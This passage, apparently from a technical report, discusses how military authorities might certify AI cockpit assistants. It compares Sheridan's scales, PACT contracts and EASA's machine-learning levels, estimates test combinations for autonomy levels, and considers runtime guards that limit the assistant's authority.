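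The sixth item is hard because engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and the UK Ministry of Defence notes that machine learning often breaks this chain. The ministry therefore requires the developer to show that the training algorithm and the data together meet the intent of the original requirement. The developer must also define the operating conditions and limit the system's behaviour, which may mean limits on place, time or function. A limit on place might, for example, forbid automatic flare release over a friendly airfield.

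An enemy can make those conditions obsolete. The European Defence Agency observes that civil operating conditions change slowly and with notice, while an adversary changes military ones deliberately to deceive the system. A classifier that recognised every missile radar in testing may encounter a new one in the first week of a war. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) found a related weakness in a civil prototype that forecasts air traffic complexity. The prototype could not detect that its forecasts were getting worse, and it did not show controllers how uncertain the forecasts were.

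The table shows which items on the list each scheme provides. "Yes" means the scheme itself provides the item, and "partly" means it provides only some of the item or provides it only in some cases.

| What the certifier needs | Sheridan scales | PACT | EASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels allowed for each task | Partly: an engineer can rate each task, but the scales do not record what else it may do | Yes: the contract lists the default and the alternatives | Partly: the allocation scheme lists the tasks, but not the form of consent |
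| Hazard at each level | Partly: the 2000 procedure considers the cost of errors, without a standard way to rate it | No: a contract records authority, not harm | Partly: developers must assess safety, but not separately for each form of consent |
| Every permitted change | No: the scales have no rules for change | Yes: the contract names the triggers, though someone may leave one out | Partly: 2A patterns are predefined, but 2B patterns are dynamic |
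| Whether the pilot knows the current level | No: the scales have no requirement for a display | Partly: the research cockpit showed levels and changes, but nobody reported testing whether pilots noticed | Partly: the human-factors objectives help, but no rule requires the display to show the form of consent |
| Whether the pilot can take the task back | Partly: level 6 includes a veto | Partly: the pilot can revoke or interrupt, with no minimum time | Partly: level 2 requires the power to override, with no minimum time |
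| Trust in the learned parts | No: the 2000 model includes reliability as a criterion, but no method for proving it | No: PACT has no requirements for training data or models | Yes, within limits: it has objectives for both, but Issue 02 excludes the most critical uses |

PACT has two "yes" entries and EASA has one, but EASA's is harder to replace. A developer using EASA's guidance could add the form of consent to each task within days, while one using PACT would need an equivalent of EASA's machine learning objectives, which took years to write. Neither scheme gives the hazard at each level, so a separate safety assessment has to provide it.

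### How many combinations to test

If an assistant has ten tasks and each can be at any of PACT's six levels, there are 6¹⁰ (60,466,176) possible combinations. Trying each one once in a simulator, at one minute per run, would take about 115 years. If every contract allows only two levels, the number of combinations falls to 2¹⁰ (1,024), and the runs take about 17 hours.

This proves that the contracts rule out nearly all the combinations, provided the software obeys them, but not that the remaining 1,024 are safe. If one of them fails once in a hundred runs, a single run will miss the fault 99% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a combination fails less than once in a thousand runs, a developer needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testing all 1,024 combinations this way would take roughly three million runs. Even then, the result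 applies to combat only if the simulator resembles it.

Changes between levels also need testing, because software that works at levels 4 and 5 may still fail when it moves between them. It might announce a chaff release at level 4, move to level 5 before the two seconds are up, and release the chaff twice. If only one task changes at a time, each of the 1,024 combinations has ten possible changes, which makes 10,240 in all. But ODIN, the assistant in the missile-attack storyboard, changed the levels of several tasks in quick succession. If any combination can change directly to any other, there are 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 changes, and testing them at a minute each would take about two years.

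Designers can reduce these numbers by tying tasks together. If five defensive tasks always change level together, they count as one task, and with the five other tasks they give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. However, the pilot can then no longer put flares at level 4 while keeping jamming at level 3.

How tasks interact matters even more. If every fault depended on the levels of at most two tasks, six runs could cover all the relevant cases. In the first run, all ten tasks are at their lower level. In the next five, each task is at its higher level in a different set of three runs, which is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three runs from five. The six runs then include all four combinations of levels for every pair of tasks.

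Six runs would be dangerously few for a real assistant, whose tasks affect one another. An evasive turn burns fuel, the resulting shortage changes the route, and the new route may pass a missile site that needs jamming. A fault in such a sequence could depend on three or more tasks and on the order in which their levels changed. Testers need to find these links between tasks before they can decide which combinations to leave out.

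The figure of 1,024 is also correct only if the same two levels are available for each task on every flight. If pilots choose from three approved sets of contracts, each with two levels per task, there are at most 3,072 combinations.

### EASA's levels as the frame

A military authority could adopt EASA's classification and objectives, then add its own requirements. The closest thing to a public proposal is a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich (Capdevila Llompart, 2023). *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* applies EASA's guidance to a camera system that helps guide a tanker's refuelling boom, analyses the gaps and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers civil standards where possible, but wants projects to check whether they apply and to consult military standards for anything they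 lack.

A military certifier has good practical reasons to use EASA's objectives. They already exist, and many suppliers build both civil and military equipment, so one body of evidence could serve the civil and military authorities. Using them would also help allies who buy the same aircraft compare what they received.

The approach suits refuelling better than missile defence. In refuelling, both aircraft cooperate, their relative positions are predictable, and nobody is normally trying to deceive the camera, whereas a combat assistant faces an enemy trying to deceive its sensors. EASA's level would also not show whether the assistant needs consent to release flares, and Issue 02 would exclude the assistant's most critical learned parts. An authority could write supplements to cover all of this, but for a fighter they might soon be longer than the original guidance.

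### PACT contracts as the specification

Alternatively, the authority could require a contract for every task and certify the set. Taylor and colleagues developed PACT for designing a cockpit, and no military authority appears to have proposed certifying aircraft this way. JSP 936 comes close to requiring the same information, though, because it requires a project to analyse every mode and level of autonomy, and the project must list them first.

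Contracts would make good test specifications because each rule has a definite outcome. For the chaff rule, a tester can set the stock to 31%, release a burst and see whether the level drops from 5 to 4.

Another advantage is that ordinary software can enforce a contract. A small program with no learned parts could hold the table of permitted levels and block any command outside it. With ten tasks, two levels for each task and one rule for moving in each direction between them, the program would have 20 rules, few enough for an assessor to check. This is a form of what the European Defence Agency calls runtime assurance, which monitors a system while it operates and corrects or limits it when it departs from its specification. The agency expects AI to make runtime assurance more important as evidence gathered before deployment becomes harder to complete.

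Such a guard would protect against an assistant exceeding its assigned authority. It would not prevent bad decisions within that authority, such as proposing a route over a missile site, which the pilot then accepts. It also could not verify a learned estimate of the pilot's workload before applying a rule that relied on it. The guard itself would need strict assurance, because a fault in it could block flares during a real missile attack.

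### EASA's evidence with PACT's contracts

Combining the two is an obvious response to the table of scores, though nobody appears to have proposed it publicly. The developer would write the contracts first, assess the hazard of each task at each permitted level, and then use the most authority the contracts allow to find the EASA level. A record for two tasks might look like this, if both use machine learning:

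| Entry | Re-routing | Flares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted PACT levels | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Rule for changes | None | 3 → 4 when the pilot selects attack mode, and back when the pilot leaves it |
| Main hazard | The pilot accepts a route over a missile site | At 3, no release against a missile; at 4, a release beside a friendly aircraft |
| EASA level, task alone | 1B | 2A |
| EASA level of the whole assistant | 2A | 2A |

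The record shows what the software may do and when, and its last row points to a set of objectives. An assessor can also see that the assistant reaches level 2A only because of the flares, which might persuade the developer to move flares to a separate system or drop the learned part of that task.

The PACT and EASA level numbers are easy to confuse. At PACT level 3 the software needs permission before acting, whereas at EASA level 3 the user can no longer intervene in everything it does. Displaying plain phrases instead of numbers would prevent this confusion for pilots, but engineers and assessors would still have to use both sets of numbers.

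Changes after certification would be more troublesome. If an air force allowed re-routing to rise to PACT level 4, that task would move from EASA level 1B to 2A, but the assistant's overall level would stay the same. A reviewer who checked only the overall level might miss the added authority. The certifier would need a rule that any newly permitted PACT level reopens the assessment. Crews might then wait months for a change that a pilot could have made in seconds during mission planning, and in wartime they would have good reason to object.

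### Stated behaviour without levels

In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. It thought the levels focused designers on the machine rather than on how people and machines work together. A certifier that followed this advice would certify statements such as "the assistant announces a flare release at least two seconds in advance, and never releases flares within 500 metres of a friendly aircraft". Such a statement specifies the time available to object, which all three schemes leave out, and a test can show whether the assistant violates it.

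ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) describes how to analyse the way functions move between a pilot and an aircraft's systems. The analysis can show whether each party has authority to match its responsibilities. It would reveal, for example, a design in which the pilot must answer for a flare release but has no time to stop it. The American standards body does not offer the guide as a means of complying with any regulation, and the guide contains no advice on which tasks software should have. The analysis helps to explain a design to a regulator, and could do so just as well alongside a scheme of levels.

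According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap distinguishes AI that is fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. This distinction affects how long test evidence stays valid. It is independent of how much authority the software has, since software that only gives advice may keep learning while software that releases flares stays fixed. It is therefore a useful addition to any of the schemes, but it does not show that the agency wants to abandon levels.

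Certifying behaviour works best for rules that engineers can state completely, such as "Never release flares within 500 metres of a friendly aircraft", although even this rule depends on recognising the aircraft. Engineers cannot fully specify "Choose a good evasive manoeuvre", and a list of approved manoeuvres would remove much of the reason for using AI. Learned software may pass thousands of tests and still fail in a situation they missed. A certifier would also need evidence about the training data and the model, including much of what EASA requires.

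The statements could also vary from one programme to the next. Defense Acquisition Magazine notes that test pilots have standard scales for workload and handling, but none designed for aircraft with AI, and that the rules often lack even the terms for testing such aircraft. One manufacturer might write "pilot-supervised release" for software that needs the pilot's consent before it acts, and another might use the same words for software that acts unless the pilot stops it. An authority could prevent this by defining a few standard phrases for the forms of consent. Those phrases would distinguish much the same forms of consent as PACT's levels 2 to 5, without the numbers.
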